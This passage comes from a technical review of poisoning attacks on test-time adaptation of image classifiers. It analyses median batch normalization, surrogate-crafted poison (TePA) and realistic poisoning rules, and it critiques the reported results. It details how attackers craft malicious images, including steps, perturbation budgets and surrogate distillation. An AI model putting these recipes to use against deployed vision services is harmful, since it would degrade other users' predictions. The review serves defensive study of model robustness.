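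Mixing is only a partial remedy, as the ten-value example shows. Suppose the training statistics match the nine benign values, with mean 0 and variance 1.67. At $\tau=0.6$ the blended mean is 4 and the blended standard deviation is about 19, so the benign value of 1 becomes $-0.16$. This is closer to the correct 0.77 than the $-0.30$ obtained without mixing, but it still has the wrong sign. Mixing reduces the attacker's contribution but doesn't bound it. Park and colleagues later replaced the batch mean with the median, which stays within the range of the benign values as long as most values are benign.

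The third defence uses only training statistics in the last BN layers and keeps $\tau=0.6$ in the earlier ones. It came from a layer-by-layer comparison in which Wu and colleagues measured the BN statistics of ResNet-50 with and without an attack. The two sets were similar in most of the 53 BN layers but diverged in the last few, most of all in layer 52. Applying the defence to the last eight layers reduced the success rate of 20 malicious images against the ordinary model by about 40 points. Extending it to the last 16 layers lowered accuracy by about two points.

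Combining mixing with late-layer training statistics, the best settings lowered the attack's success rate on ImageNet-C with 20 malicious images by about 50 percentage points for the ordinary model and 40 for the adversarially trained models, with little loss of accuracy. With 40 malicious images, the success rate fell by only about 20 points for the ordinary model, to roughly 80%, but by about 70 points for the adversarially trained models.

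An operator would also have to choose $\tau$ and the number of protected layers in advance. Wu and colleagues chose theirs using accuracy on labelled corrupted images. A deployed system has no such labels, and the best setting depends on how far the incoming images have shifted, which the operator does not know.

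## Median batch normalization as a defence

Median batch normalization (MedBN), proposed by Park and colleagues, replaces the batch mean with the batch median in each BN layer. Mixing in training statistics weakens an attacker's influence on the mean without setting a limit on it, and requires the operator to choose a mixing weight, whereas MedBN has no parameter to choose. An operator can add MedBN to a trained network without retraining, and it works with any TTA method that normalizes with the current batch.

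For one feature with values $z_{bhw}$ over the images and positions of the batch, the layer computes

$$\eta=\mathrm{med}\{z_{bhw}\},\qquad \rho^2=\frac{1}{BHW}\sum_{b,h,w}(z_{bhw}-\eta)^2 ,$$

and uses them in place of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$. Only the centre is a median. The spread $\rho$ still comes from a mean, now of squared distances from the median.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose an attacker controls $m$ of the $n$ values in a batch. Park and colleagues prove two things:

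- For any $m\geq1$, the attacker can move the mean of the batch arbitrarily far from the benign mean.
- For $m<n/2$, the median of the batch stays within a finite distance of the benign median, whatever the attacker does.

If the attacker sets all $m$ values to the benign mean plus some number $L$, the batch mean equals the benign mean plus $mL/n$. The attacker can make $L$ as large as they like. In the ten-value example, $L=100$ and $m/n=1/10$, which gives the shift of 10 found earlier.

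The median always lies between the smallest and largest benign values. Even if the median is itself a malicious value, at least one benign value lies on each side of it, because the malicious values are too few to fill half the batch. Its distance from the benign median is therefore at most the width of the benign range.

The benign range can be wide, so the median's protection weakens well before the attacker controls half the batch. The attacker moves the median furthest by placing every malicious value on the same side. With 10% of the batch malicious, the median moves to about the 56th percentile of the benign values. With 20% it reaches the 62nd or 63rd, and with 40% the 83rd. For normally distributed features, those shifts are 0.14, 0.32 and 0.97 standard deviations.

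The paper's formula for the median gives the smallest value that exceeds at least half the batch. When the batch size $n$ is even, this is the upper of the two middle values. When $n$ is odd, it is the value one place above the middle, and the second part of the theorem fails if the attacker controls $(n-1)/2$ values. It would not fail in this case with the ordinary median.

### The ten values under MedBN

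Take the same batch as before: nine benign values from $-2$ to $2$ and a malicious 100. By the paper's definition the median is 0.5, because five values lie below it. The spread is

$$\rho^2=\frac{17.25+99.5^2}{10}=991.75,\qquad \rho\approx31.5 ,$$

where 17.25 is the sum of the nine benign squared distances. The benign value of 1 becomes $(1-0.5)/31.5\approx0.016$. It keeps its sign, which it lost under ordinary BN, but it has almost vanished. Without an attack it would be 0.77.

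All nine benign values now lie between $-0.08$ and $0.05$. They are squeezed together about as tightly as under ordinary BN, where they ran from $-0.40$ to $-0.27$, but MedBN has removed the common shift. If the attacker replaces 100 with a million, the benign values go to zero instead of $-1/3$. An attacker with unlimited values can still drive a feature's benign values to zero but can no longer push them in a chosen direction.

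The theorem does not cover the spread, and a single value at distance $L$ from the median makes $\rho$ at least $L/\sqrt n$. It also applies to only one layer at a time. The benign values that reach the second BN layer already depend on the statistics of the first, so the attacker could have altered the "benign range" in a deep layer.

### Bounded pixels and the median absolute deviation

In a real network, valid pixels cannot produce a feature value of a million, which limits the damage to the spread. Park and colleagues measured this damage in a 26-layer ResNet by comparing the statistics of attacked batches with those of the benign images alone. In the deeper layers, malicious images disturbed both the centre and the spread less under MedBN than under ordinary BN. They also stayed close to the benign images under MedBN, whereas they became outliers under ordinary BN. A plausible explanation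 is that each distorted layer helps the attacker produce more extreme values in the next, and the medians interrupt this build-up early.

A defence could also estimate the spread robustly, using the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of $|z-\eta|$. In the example it is 1.5, so the benign value of 1 becomes 0.33, much better than 0.016. Park and colleagues tried MAD but rejected it because it raised the error rate when there was no attack. On ImageNet-C the error rate on benign images was 66.6% with ordinary BN, 69.6% with MedBN and 85.1% with MAD. On CIFAR-10-C the rates were 14.9%, 15.2% and 18.4%. MAD did cut the success rate of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10-C from 19.2% to 2.9%, but in indiscriminate attacks it left more errors than MedBN on all three benchmarks.

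Part of that loss may be avoidable. For normally distributed features, the MAD is only about two thirds of the standard deviation, so dividing by it makes every feature roughly 1.5 times as large as in training. Statisticians usually multiply the MAD by a constant to correct for this, but Park and colleagues' formula does not include one.

### Attack results with and without MedBN

The main tests use the Distribution Invading Attack at corruption severity 5, in batches of 200 images. Each batch under attack contains 40 malicious images on the CIFAR benchmarks and 20 on ImageNet-C. The attacker has white-box access and knows that MedBN is in place. In the instant setting, the model adapts to benign batches until the attack arrives in one batch. In the cumulative setting, every batch contains malicious images. The table gives the share of targeted attacks that succeed.

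| Benchmark | Method | Instant, ordinary BN | Instant, MedBN | Cumulative, ordinary BN | Cumulative, MedBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Batch statistics alone | 83.9% | 19.2% | 84.0% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10-C | TENT | 72.4% | 18.4% | 74.2% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Batch statistics alone | 91.8% | 2.8% | 91.4% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-100-C | TENT | 79.3% | 4.2% | 74.4% | 3.5% |
| ImageNet-C | Batch statistics alone | 97.8% | 0.4% | 97.6% | 0.3% |
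| ImageNet-C | TENT | 91.5% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 0.4% |

These reductions are large, and larger than those from the defence Wu and colleagues proposed, which combines mixing with late-layer training statistics. In the instant setting, that defence left attack success rates of 33.9%, 16.6% and 32.2% on the three benchmarks.

Median batch normalization is weakest on CIFAR-10-C. Ordinary misclassification accounts for only about two points of the remaining 19% attack success rate. The rate rises with the attacker's share of the batch, from 7.1% with 10 malicious images to 26.8% with 60 and 38.3% with 80, which is still less than half the batch. On CIFAR-100-C, even 80 malicious images succeeded in only 4.3% of trials. The defence is less effective on both datasets when batches are small. With about 20% of a 16-image batch malicious, targeted attacks succeeded in 29.1% of trials on CIFAR-10-C and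 12.7% on CIFAR-100-C.

Park and colleagues also tested image segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. With one malicious image in a batch of three, the attacker could change the label of a chosen pixel in 69.2% of trials under ordinary BN and in none under MedBN.

A simpler defence comes close to MedBN on the CIFAR benchmarks. Park and colleagues ran ordinary BN with a running average that starts from the training statistics and gives each new batch a weight of one fifth. In the instant setting, this alone cut targeted success to 18.2% on CIFAR-10-C, slightly better than MedBN on raw batch statistics, and to 8.7% on CIFAR-100-C. It did not reduce accuracy on either. MedBN was clearly stronger on ImageNet-C, where the running average alone left targeted success at 11.0%. Combining the two defences cut success to 8.7%, 1.6% and 0.3% on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C respectively.

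The cumulative results need caution because, despite its name, the cumulative attack is not designed to cause lasting damage. It optimizes each batch's malicious images against the benign images in the same batch, using the shortcut that ignores weight updates. The results show little lasting damage. In indiscriminate attacks on TENT on ImageNet-C, the benign error rate was 72.8% in the instant setting and 72.4% in the cumulative one. On CIFAR-10-C, the printed averages for the cumulative attack do not match the results for the 15 corruptions they summarize. Recalculated from those results, TENT's error rate is about 31%, three points higher than under the instant attack, and MedBN lowers it to about 21%. These experiments therefore show that MedBN keeps protecting the batch statistics over a long attack, but they barely test it against poison designed to cause damage through weight updates.

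### The cost in clean accuracy

Park and colleagues call the loss of accuracy negligible, which is fair for CIFAR-10-C but hard to accept for ImageNet-C. The next table gives error rates on benign images, without an attack and under the instant indiscriminate attack.

| Benchmark | Method | No attack, ordinary BN | No attack, MedBN | Attack, ordinary BN | Attack, MedBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
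| CIFAR-10-C | Batch statistics alone | 14.9% | 15.2% | 31.0% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-10-C | TENT | 13.7% | 14.1% | 28.1% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Batch statistics alone | 40.1% | 40.8% | 59.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100-C | TENT | 37.7% | 39.7% | 55.1% | 47.0% |
| ImageNet-C | Batch statistics alone | 66.6% | 69.6% | 81.5% | 69.7% |
| ImageNet-C | TENT | 61.1% | 68.4% | 72.8% | 68.0% |

On ImageNet-C, MedBN raises TENT's error rate by 7.3 points when there is no attack. TENT's gradient steps lower the error rate by only 5.5 points compared with using batch statistics alone, so TENT with MedBN has an error rate 1.8 points higher than batch statistics alone.

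Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If the operator cares only about the average error rate, and an attacked batch doesn't affect later ones, then by these figures MedBN lowers TENT's average error on CIFAR-10-C once about 5% of batches are attacked, and on ImageNet-C once about 60% are. An operator who fears a single targeted mistake, such as a misread road sign, would have more reason to use MedBN, since it nearly eliminates such mistakes on ImageNet-C.

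### Why entropy and confidence filters miss these images

Some TTA methods filter their inputs, but malicious images can pass these filters, so a new normalization layer may still be useful. ETA skips images with high entropy. SoTTA, a method built for streams that contain irrelevant or noisy images, skips those that the model classifies with low confidence. When Park and colleagues made 20% of each CIFAR-10-C batch malicious, at least 15% of the images that passed the filters were malicious. If a filter let every benign image through, a 15% share would mean that about 28 of the 40 malicious images in a batch also passed.

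The malicious images cluster at low entropy, which means the model classifies them confidently, whereas both filters rely on it being uncertain about harmful images. The Distribution Invading Attack doesn't optimize for this, since its loss is computed on other users' images. A likely cause is that the attacker needs extreme feature values to move a mean, and these tend to favour one class strongly. In the attack from *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026), the malicious images had even lower entropy than the benign ones. Nguyen and Nguyen attribute this to the optimization, which reduces uncertainty to secure the attacker's label.

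Confident images also produce small gradients, so sharpness-aware steps, which guard against large gradients, have little effect on them. In the two-class formula for TENT, the gradient on the score is about 26 times smaller for an image with probability 0.999 for its class than for one with probability 0.7.

ETA's filter did not help against the attacks. With ordinary BN, instant targeted attacks succeeded slightly more often against ETA than against TENT on all three benchmarks (75.1% compared with 72.4% on CIFAR-10-C). They succeeded much less often against SoTTA (21.5%), but Park and colleagues attribute this to its running average of batch statistics.

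Filters may still stop simpler poisoning attacks. Su and colleagues expected images optimized for high entropy to be less effective against a confidence threshold, so they designed a low-entropy attack. But they also list thresholding as a promising defence.

### Attackers who adapt to the median

Park and colleagues test an adaptive attack against MedBN in their appendix. The attack adds a penalty on the gap between the median of the malicious values and the median of the benign ones, to align the two. Against TENT with MedBN on CIFAR-10-C, it succeeded in 7.5% of trials, compared with 18.4% for the ordinary white-box attack. An attacker who knew only the model's initial parameters succeeded in 11.2%.

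The adaptive test is weak evidence of robustness. Its penalty also weakened the attack on ordinary BN, cutting the success rate from 72.4% to 31.9%. The penalty therefore handicaps the attacker whatever the defence, and no sensible attacker would use it. It also does nothing to exploit the spread, which the theorem does not cover.

Nguyen and Nguyen raise a more serious objection, arguing that MedBN works mainly by *gradient masking*, which means it deprives the attacker's optimizer of useful gradients without removing the underlying weakness. A small change to any value other than the median doesn't change the median, so the median's gradient is zero with respect to nearly every value in the batch. An attacker who optimizes through MedBN therefore gets almost no information about how to move the median. To avoid this problem, Nguyen and Nguyen crafted their images on a copy of the model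 with ordinary BN, then sent them to a model with MedBN. Their attack, which targets only images carrying a chosen trigger, still succeeded about 80% of the time.

The objection is partly right. The bound on the median is a theorem and holds however the attacker finds the images. The spread isn't masked either, because its gradient with respect to a value $x_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial\rho^2}{\partial x_i}=\frac{2\,(x_i-\eta)}{n}$$

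for every value except the median. But a bounded shift can still be large enough to do harm, and an optimizer that sees only the spread will miss it. The attacks that Park and colleagues describe compute their gradients through the median statistics, so their low success rates probably overstate the protection. A direct check would be to craft the Distribution Invading Attack on an ordinary-BN copy and replay the images against MedBN, which would separate the effect of the defence from the difference between the two attacks.

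*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) still describes MedBN as the one robust TTA method in its review aimed specifically at malicious images. Su and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction, saying that the threat to a defence like MedBN is exaggerated when the attacker is assumed to see the benign images, because such an attacker can tailor the poison to the current batch.

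## Test-time poisoning with images crafted on a surrogate model

Cong and colleagues designed test-time poisoning attacks (TePA), which, unlike the Distribution Invading Attack, don't require the model's current weights or a view of the other images in the batch. The attacker trains a surrogate model, uses it to craft poisoned images in advance, and submits them to the real model like any other user. These are cumulative attacks, and the attacker aims to lower overall accuracy rather than target a particular image or label.

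The four targets are DUA, TENT, RPL and the online version of TTT, which adapts to one image at a time. For TTT, Cong and colleagues use networks with group normalization instead of BN, so poisoned images can do harm only by changing the weights. Wu and colleagues had tried this kind of attack using only upside-down images. TePA optimizes the images, which gives a better idea of how much damage such an attack can do.

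### What the attacker knows

This is a grey-box attack. The attacker knows which TTA method the model uses and has images similar to the model's training data. The attacker doesn't know the network's architecture, weights or training settings, never looks at its predictions, and cannot choose when the poison arrives relative to other users' images. Cong and colleagues defend the assumption that the attacker knows the TTA method by analogy with cryptography, where designers publish their methods so that others can check them.

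The surrogates differ from the targets, as the threat model requires. The targets are ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The surrogates are trained on 70,000 ImageNet pictures shrunk to CIFAR's image size, so the two training sets share no images. In the attacks on TENT and RPL, the surrogate is VGG-11, an older and simpler network. In the attacks on TTT, it is a ResNet-18 with a rotation branch. This surrogate closely resembles the targets, so the TTT results are a weaker test of whether poison transfers between networks.

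### Three kinds of poison

**Images that defeat the rotation task.** Against TTT, the attacker looks for a pattern of noise that makes the rotation task fail at all four angles:

1. Turn an ordinary image to one of the angles.
2. Change its pixels over 20 small steps to raise the surrogate's rotation loss. Random resizing along the way keeps the noise from fitting the surrogate too closely.
3. Do the same for the other three angles, starting each time from the image as changed so far.
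4. Go through all four angles three times.

On one target, the rotation loss was around 1.5 for the poisoned images and close to 0 for benign ones. Guessing among four angles at random gives a loss of $\ln 4\approx1.39$, so the target does no better than chance on them. TTT then adjusts the feature stem to reduce this loss, and the classifier, which uses the same stem, gets worse.

**Gaussian noise.** DUA has no loss to attack. It only averages feature statistics, so the attacker adds random noise to an ordinary image:

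$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,n,\qquad n\sim\mathcal N(0,\,0.8).$$

With the default $\varepsilon=32/255$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 29 brightness levels out of 255. The attacker needs no surrogate model or gradients. The noise shifts the means and variances inside the network, and DUA's running averages carry the shift to later images.

**High-entropy images.** Against TENT and RPL, the attacker searches for the small change $\delta$ that makes the surrogate $f_s$ as unsure as possible:

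$$\max_{\delta}\ H\big(f_s(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

The search takes 200 steps of size $1/255$. The attack uses the same images against both methods, because RPL's loss also rises as the probability of the favoured class falls.

The default budget of $32/255$ lets the attack change each pixel's value by up to an eighth of its range, four times the nearly invisible change that Wu and colleagues tested. Attacks with budgets of $8/255$ and $16/255$ did less damage to all four methods.

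### Does high entropy give large updates?

Su and colleagues explain the attack on TENT by saying that high-entropy images "would induce high updating gradient". The gradient formula shows that this is only partly right. Let $z_j$ be the logit of class $j$ (the score before the model converts scores to probabilities), so that $p_c=e^{z_c}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Raising one logit changes every probability:

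$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_j}=p_c\,(\mathbb 1[c=j]-p_j).$$

Substituting this into the derivative of $H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$ gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_j}=-\sum_c(\log p_c+1)\,p_c\,(\mathbb 1[c=j]-p_j)
=-p_j(\log p_j+1)+p_j\sum_c p_c(\log p_c+1).$$

The last sum equals $1-H$, so

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_j}=-p_j\,(\log p_j+H).$$

*Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) contains the same derivation. A step that lowers entropy raises the logit of every class with $p_j>e^{-H}$ and lowers the logit of every class with $p_j<e^{-H}$. If an image has the highest possible entropy, all $C$ classes are equally likely, so $\log p_j=-\log C$ and $H=\log C$. The derivative of the entropy with respect to each logit is then zero, so the image doesn't move the logits.

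With two classes, the formula reduces to the one given earlier for TENT, $-z\,p(1-p)$, where $z$ is the difference between the two logits.

| Probability of the favoured class | Entropy | Size of the gradient on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.097 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.178 |
| 0.82 | 0.471 | 0.224 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.198 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.045 |

The size peaks where $z(2p-1)=1$, at $p\approx0.82$. Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues (2021) report the same peak in *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation*. They consider it a flaw in TENT because the model learns almost nothing from its most confident predictions, which are also the most trustworthy.

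The gradient peaks at a different probability when there are more classes. Suppose the favoured class among ten has probability $p$ and the other nine share the rest equally. The gradient on its logit then has size $p(1-p)\ln\frac{9p}{1-p}$, which peaks at about 0.64 when $p\approx0.67$. It is about 0.07 at $p=0.99$ and zero at $p=0.1$. Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, likewise find that the gradient vanishes as the probability approaches 1 or $1/C$.

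Raising the entropy of a confidently classified image enlarges the update up to a point, then shrinks it. The poison that Cong and colleagues made seems to stay below that point. The average entropy of their poisoned batches on TENT stayed below 1, while the maximum for ten classes is $\ln10\approx2.3$. In the ten-class example, an entropy of 1 means $p\approx0.78$, which is still more confident than the prediction that gives the largest update. This comparison assumes that each image's entropy is close to the batch average. An attacker with a better surrogate who pushed entropy to its maximum could end up with weaker poison.

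RPL behaves differently because it uses one class as the label and trains towards it. The gradient on that class's logit has size $p^{\,q}(1-p)$. With $q=0.8$, the setting used here, it peaks at 0.29 when $p\approx0.44$, less than half of TENT's peak. At $p=0.1$ it is still 0.14, so an image still updates an RPL model when the model is completely uncertain about its class.

All of this concerns the logits, whereas the attack has to change weights. For the BN scale $\gamma$, the chain rule gives

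$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial\gamma}=\sum_j\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial\gamma},$$

and the second factor depends on the network and the image. If all the logit gradients are zero, the weight gradient is zero too, whatever the network. Otherwise entropy is a poor guide to its size. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, a plot of entropy against gradient size for a ResNet-50 shows that a filter on entropy removes only some of the images with large gradients. Other images with low entropy also have large gradients.

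The direction of the update probably matters as much as its size. When the model gives every class nearly the same probability, its top guess is close to arbitrary, but TENT still strengthens it. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) similarly suggests that very uncertain images can hurt adaptation even without an attacker, because their gradients may be biased and unreliable. A high-entropy guess can still be correct, however, and Su and colleagues later designed a stronger high-entropy attack that also pushes the true class's probability towards zero.

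### How much accuracy the attacks destroy

Cong and colleagues measure accuracy on 1,000 separate benign images after each set of poisoned images. When they test TENT and RPL, the batch contains only benign images, so poisoned images can't distort its means and variances, and any loss of accuracy must come from the altered BN scales and shifts. The experiments therefore measure lasting damage. They leave out the immediate effect that the Distribution Invading Attack exploits, in which malicious images change the statistics of the batch they share with benign ones.

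TTT lost the most accuracy on blurred images. A frozen ResNet-18 trained for TTT classified 61.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the harshest glass blur. With TTT switched on, its accuracy fell to 30.9% after 50 poisoned images and 27.0% after 100.

In experiments on the order of arrival, Cong and colleagues also ran all four methods on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. These results allow a comparison between methods, although the TTT figures differ slightly from those above because they come from different runs.

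| Method | Poisoned images | Blurred images, before | Blurred images, after | Clean images, before | Clean images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 100 | 62.9% | 26.0% | 93.5% | 86.6% |
| DUA | 100 | 58.1% | 46.3% | 93.0% | 65.4% |
| TENT | 8,000 (40 batches) | 63.9% | 57.4% | 91.6% | 84.4% |
| RPL | 8,000 (40 batches) | 63.9% | 60.0% | 91.6% | 87.9% |

On blurred images, TENT and RPL lost much less accuracy than TTT and DUA, although they received 80 times as many poisoned images. On clean images, TENT lost about as much as TTT. After the same 40 poisoned batches, TENT's accuracy fell by 12.5 percentage points on fog and 15.2 on low contrast, while RPL's fell by 7.7 and 10.1. Even after these losses, the models kept much of the benefit of adaptation. An RPL model based on ResNet-50 still classified 68.7% of low-contrast images correctly after 40 poisoned batches, down from 81.3%,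 compared with 24.9% for the frozen network. On clean images, which need no adaptation, the poisoned models did worse than the frozen ones.

Cong and colleagues attribute TTT's greater weakness to the number of parameters it updates, since it changes the entire feature stem while the other methods change only BN layers. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count. TTT also takes a separate step for every image, whereas TENT and RPL average over 200, and the TTT surrogate was the one most like its target.

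They attribute RPL's advantage over TENT to its narrower range of loss values. A more direct reason may be that RPL's largest possible gradient on the favoured logit is less than half of TENT's, as calculated above. RPL also gained less from benign images, so it seems to learn less from any image.

### The fall from 76.2% to 41.8%

Cong and colleagues report in their abstract that ten poisoned images cut accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. This drop of 34.37 points comes from an attack on DUA, although they attribute it to TTT in the introduction. The plot cited for this result in the results section shows attacks on DUA, for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. The table of frozen models confirms this. The ordinary ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 76.20%, while the version built for TTT starts at 65.20%. In the corresponding plot for TTT, clean accuracy stays at roughly 60% or more after 100 poisoned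 images.

According to the same sentence in the introduction, TTT loses 6.13 points when a tenth of the incoming images are poisoned. This figure may also be misattributed. It cannot be for TTT on clean images, at least with the ResNet-18 tested on mixed streams, because that model lost only 4.9 points there when half the stream was poisoned.

The correction matters because DUA gives the earliest images the most weight, which makes it unusually easy to disturb at the start. Multiplying out its update rule shows that the first ten images determine about 55% of the running statistics. Ten images that arrive after a long benign stream determine only about 5%.

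The measurements fit this calculation. On a fresh ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, 20 noisy images cut DUA's clean accuracy from 93.0% to 77.5%. After 500 benign images, 20 noisy images cut it only from 91.8% to 91.4%. So ten images can seriously damage a DUA model that has just started, but they would hardly affect one that has been running for a while.

The noise isn't especially harmful compared with ordinary images whose corruption differs from that of the test images, either. When Cong and colleagues let DUA adapt to benign low-contrast images and then tested it on blurred ones, its accuracy was 39.3%, lower than the 42.0% after 500 noisy images. A sudden change in the weather might therefore harm DUA about as much as an attacker. For DUA, this result contradicts their conclusion that poison always does the most damage.

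### When benign images arrive as well

Real attackers share the model with other users. Cong and colleagues simulated this by poisoning each incoming sample with probability $P$, in streams of 100 images for TTT and DUA and 40 batches for TENT and RPL. TTT's clean accuracy fell from 93.4% with no poison to 88.5% at $P=0.5$ and 86.6% at $P=0.8$.

Setting $P=0.2$ lowered TENT's accuracy by 2.9 points on clean images, 6.6 under glass blur, 4.9 in fog and 11.6 at low contrast. The loss under blur is enough to cancel the benefit of TENT's gradient steps. In the order experiments, 40 benign batches raised accuracy on blurred images from 63.9% to 68.9%. Subtracting 6.6 points leaves about 62.3%, slightly less than the model achieved with batch statistics alone.

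Su and colleagues criticize TePA for poisoning the model before adaptation begins, which they consider unrealistic. The criticism fits TePA's main experiments but not these mixed streams. Su and colleagues also retested the high-entropy poison inside a stream of benign images, crafting it on the source model itself. The table gives error rates on benign images at corruption severity 5.

| Benchmark | Method | No attack | High-entropy poison |
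|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | TENT | 19.7% | 33.8% |
| CIFAR-10-C | RPL | 21.0% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10-C | CoTTA | 16.5% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100-C | TENT | 60.3% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C | RPL | 47.1% | 82.0% |
| CIFAR-100-C | CoTTA | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet-C | TENT | 63.5% | 75.4% |
| ImageNet-C | CoTTA | 63.0% | 62.8% |

The poison therefore works on a larger benchmark than the two that Cong and colleagues used, but it barely affects CoTTA, which averages its weights over time. RPL appears robust on CIFAR-10-C, but on CIFAR-100-C the poison added 35 points to RPL's error and only 16 to TENT's.

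### Order and recovery

If an attacker cannot control when the poisoned images arrive, benign images may undo the damage. Cong and colleagues tested this by feeding each model a block of poisoned images and a block of benign ones, in both orders. The benign images had the same corruption as the test images, which is the most favourable case for recovery. The table shows accuracy on blurred CIFAR-10 images.

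| Method | Benign images | Poisoned images | Benign only | Poison only | Poison last | Benign last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 500 | 400 | 66.1% | 24.0% | 26.5% | 49.8% |
| TTT | 5,000 | 400 | 71.4% | 24.0% | 34.0% | 71.5% |
| DUA | 500 | 500 | 67.0% | 42.0% | 44.4% | 66.2% |
| TENT | 8,000 | 8,000 | 68.9% | 57.4% | 59.7% | 60.9% |
| RPL | 8,000 | 8,000 | 65.6% | about 60% | 59.8% | 62.7% |

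DUA's accuracy depends almost entirely on the most recent images. With equal numbers of benign and poisoned images, its accuracy returns to 66.2% if the benign ones come last but drops to 44.4% if the poisoned ones do. Each new image gets a weight of 0.5% in the running statistics, so the latest 500 images determine about 92% of them. The damage is therefore not permanent, but the attacker can renew it by continuing to send noise.

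TTT also recovers, but recovery takes more images than the attack. After 100 poisoned images cut accuracy on blurred images from 62.9% to 26.0%, 500 benign images brought it back to only 57.4%, and 2,000 to 67.3%. Fifty benign images after 400 poisoned ones did not help at all, leaving accuracy at 22.4%. Accuracy on clean images returned much faster, rising from 80.4% to 90.6% after 50 clean images. Adapting to benign images before the attack gave some protection. After 5,000 of them, 100 poisoned images reduced accuracy on blurred images to 48.8%, compared with 26.0% on a fresh model.

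After 40 poisoned batches, 40 benign ones brought TENT back to 60.9%, eight points below a model that had received only the benign batches. For RPL, the gap was three points. Cong and colleagues conclude that recovery is inevitable and that the trends are similar across the four methods, but these figures don't support that. Perhaps both methods would recover with more benign images, but the experiment didn't test this.

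A likely reason for the difference is that TENT and RPL have no built-in forgetting. DUA's averages give older images less weight with every update, while a gradient step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ stays until other steps reverse it. TENT will probably also recover slowly, because under the entropy formula, images that the model classifies confidently produce only small corrections. Each poisoned image does less damage to TENT and RPL than to TTT and DUA, but the damage may last longer.

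### Four defences

Cong and colleagues tested four defences on one target, a ResNet-18 with TTT, using 100 poisoned images and foggy test images. They state that the other methods show similar trends.

Three of the defences process every incoming image, since the operator cannot tell which ones are poisoned:

- *Bit-depth reduction* rounds pixel values to fewer levels. Cong and colleagues tried 4 bits and 2 bits.
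- *Random resizing and padding* changes the image's size slightly and adds a border of black pixels, to disrupt the precise pattern of the noise.
- *JPEG compression* discards fine detail.

Under all three processing methods, accuracy kept falling as the poison arrived, probably in part because the perturbation is large. At 4 bits, neighbouring levels are 17 brightness steps apart, so a change of 32 steps survives the rounding. Stronger processing also removes detail that the classifier needs, and accuracy fell further as JPEG quality went down.

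For the fourth defence, adversarial training, Cong and colleagues trained the source model on ordinary images together with images from their own poison generator, at budgets of $4/255$ and $8/255$. Poisoned images with the larger default budget then no longer reduced accuracy, but the model became less accurate on benign images, and each pass through the training data took about 13 times as long.

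In their list of contributions, Cong and colleagues nevertheless write that none of the four defences is effective. They are more accurate in their conclusion, where they acknowledge that adversarial training prevents the damage but object to its drawbacks. Whether those drawbacks rule it out depends on the operator, since a 13-fold increase in training time is manageable for a small CIFAR network but a serious obstacle for a large model.

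The evidence that adversarial training works is also limited. The model trained against the same generator that produced the attack, and the test ended after 100 images. When Wu and colleagues tried adversarial training against the Distribution Invading Attack, it worked well against a few malicious images but much less well against many. Cong and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the defence and crafts the poison on an adversarially trained surrogate.

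## Poisoning without access to other users' images

Su and colleagues argue that both earlier attacks made TTA look more dangerous than it is, because each relies on an advantage that a real attacker would rarely have. They propose stricter rules, called realistic test-time data poisoning (RTTDP), and design an attack that follows them. Under these rules, methods that average their weights over time were almost unharmed on the CIFAR benchmarks. TENT fared far worse than it had against the older attacks.

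### The case that earlier tests overstated the risk

Su and colleagues object to three assumptions:

- The Distribution Invading Attack reads the model's current weights. These change with every batch on the provider's servers, where a customer can't see them. An attacker might know the starting weights, because many systems build on public models.
- The same attack reads other users' images, which cloud services normally keep private.
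- TePA's main experiments poison the model before anyone else uses it, but a real attacker can't control the order of the queries.

They add that every image an attacker submits should count towards a budget, and that an attacker shouldn't take over the whole stream.

The new rules restrict the attacker's access and timing but let it poison many images, by default half of all those coming in. It can change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range, or about 77 brightness levels out of 255, which is more than twice TePA's default. Su and colleagues say that the heavy corruption in the benchmark images makes the added noise less noticeable. Unlike Cong and colleagues' attacker, theirs also knows the exact architecture and weights of the source model.

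The rules describe a public service in which one model adapts to all its customers' images. None of these attack papers names a real service that works this way. Su and colleagues base their argument on how "a standard cloud service" restricts access to queries, and Nguyen and Nguyen assume "a shared TTA service". "Realistic" here therefore means consistent with ordinary cloud practice, and the risk is hypothetical until someone runs such a system.

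### Copying the model from its answers

The attacker keeps a surrogate model, which starts as a copy of the source model. Whenever the attacker submits a batch $\mathcal B_a$, the service returns its predicted probabilities $p(x)$, and the attacker trains the surrogate's probabilities $\hat p(x)$ to match them by reducing

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dist}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal B_a|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal B_a}\tfrac12\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,\hat p(x)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat p(x)\,\|\,p(x)\big)\Big].$$

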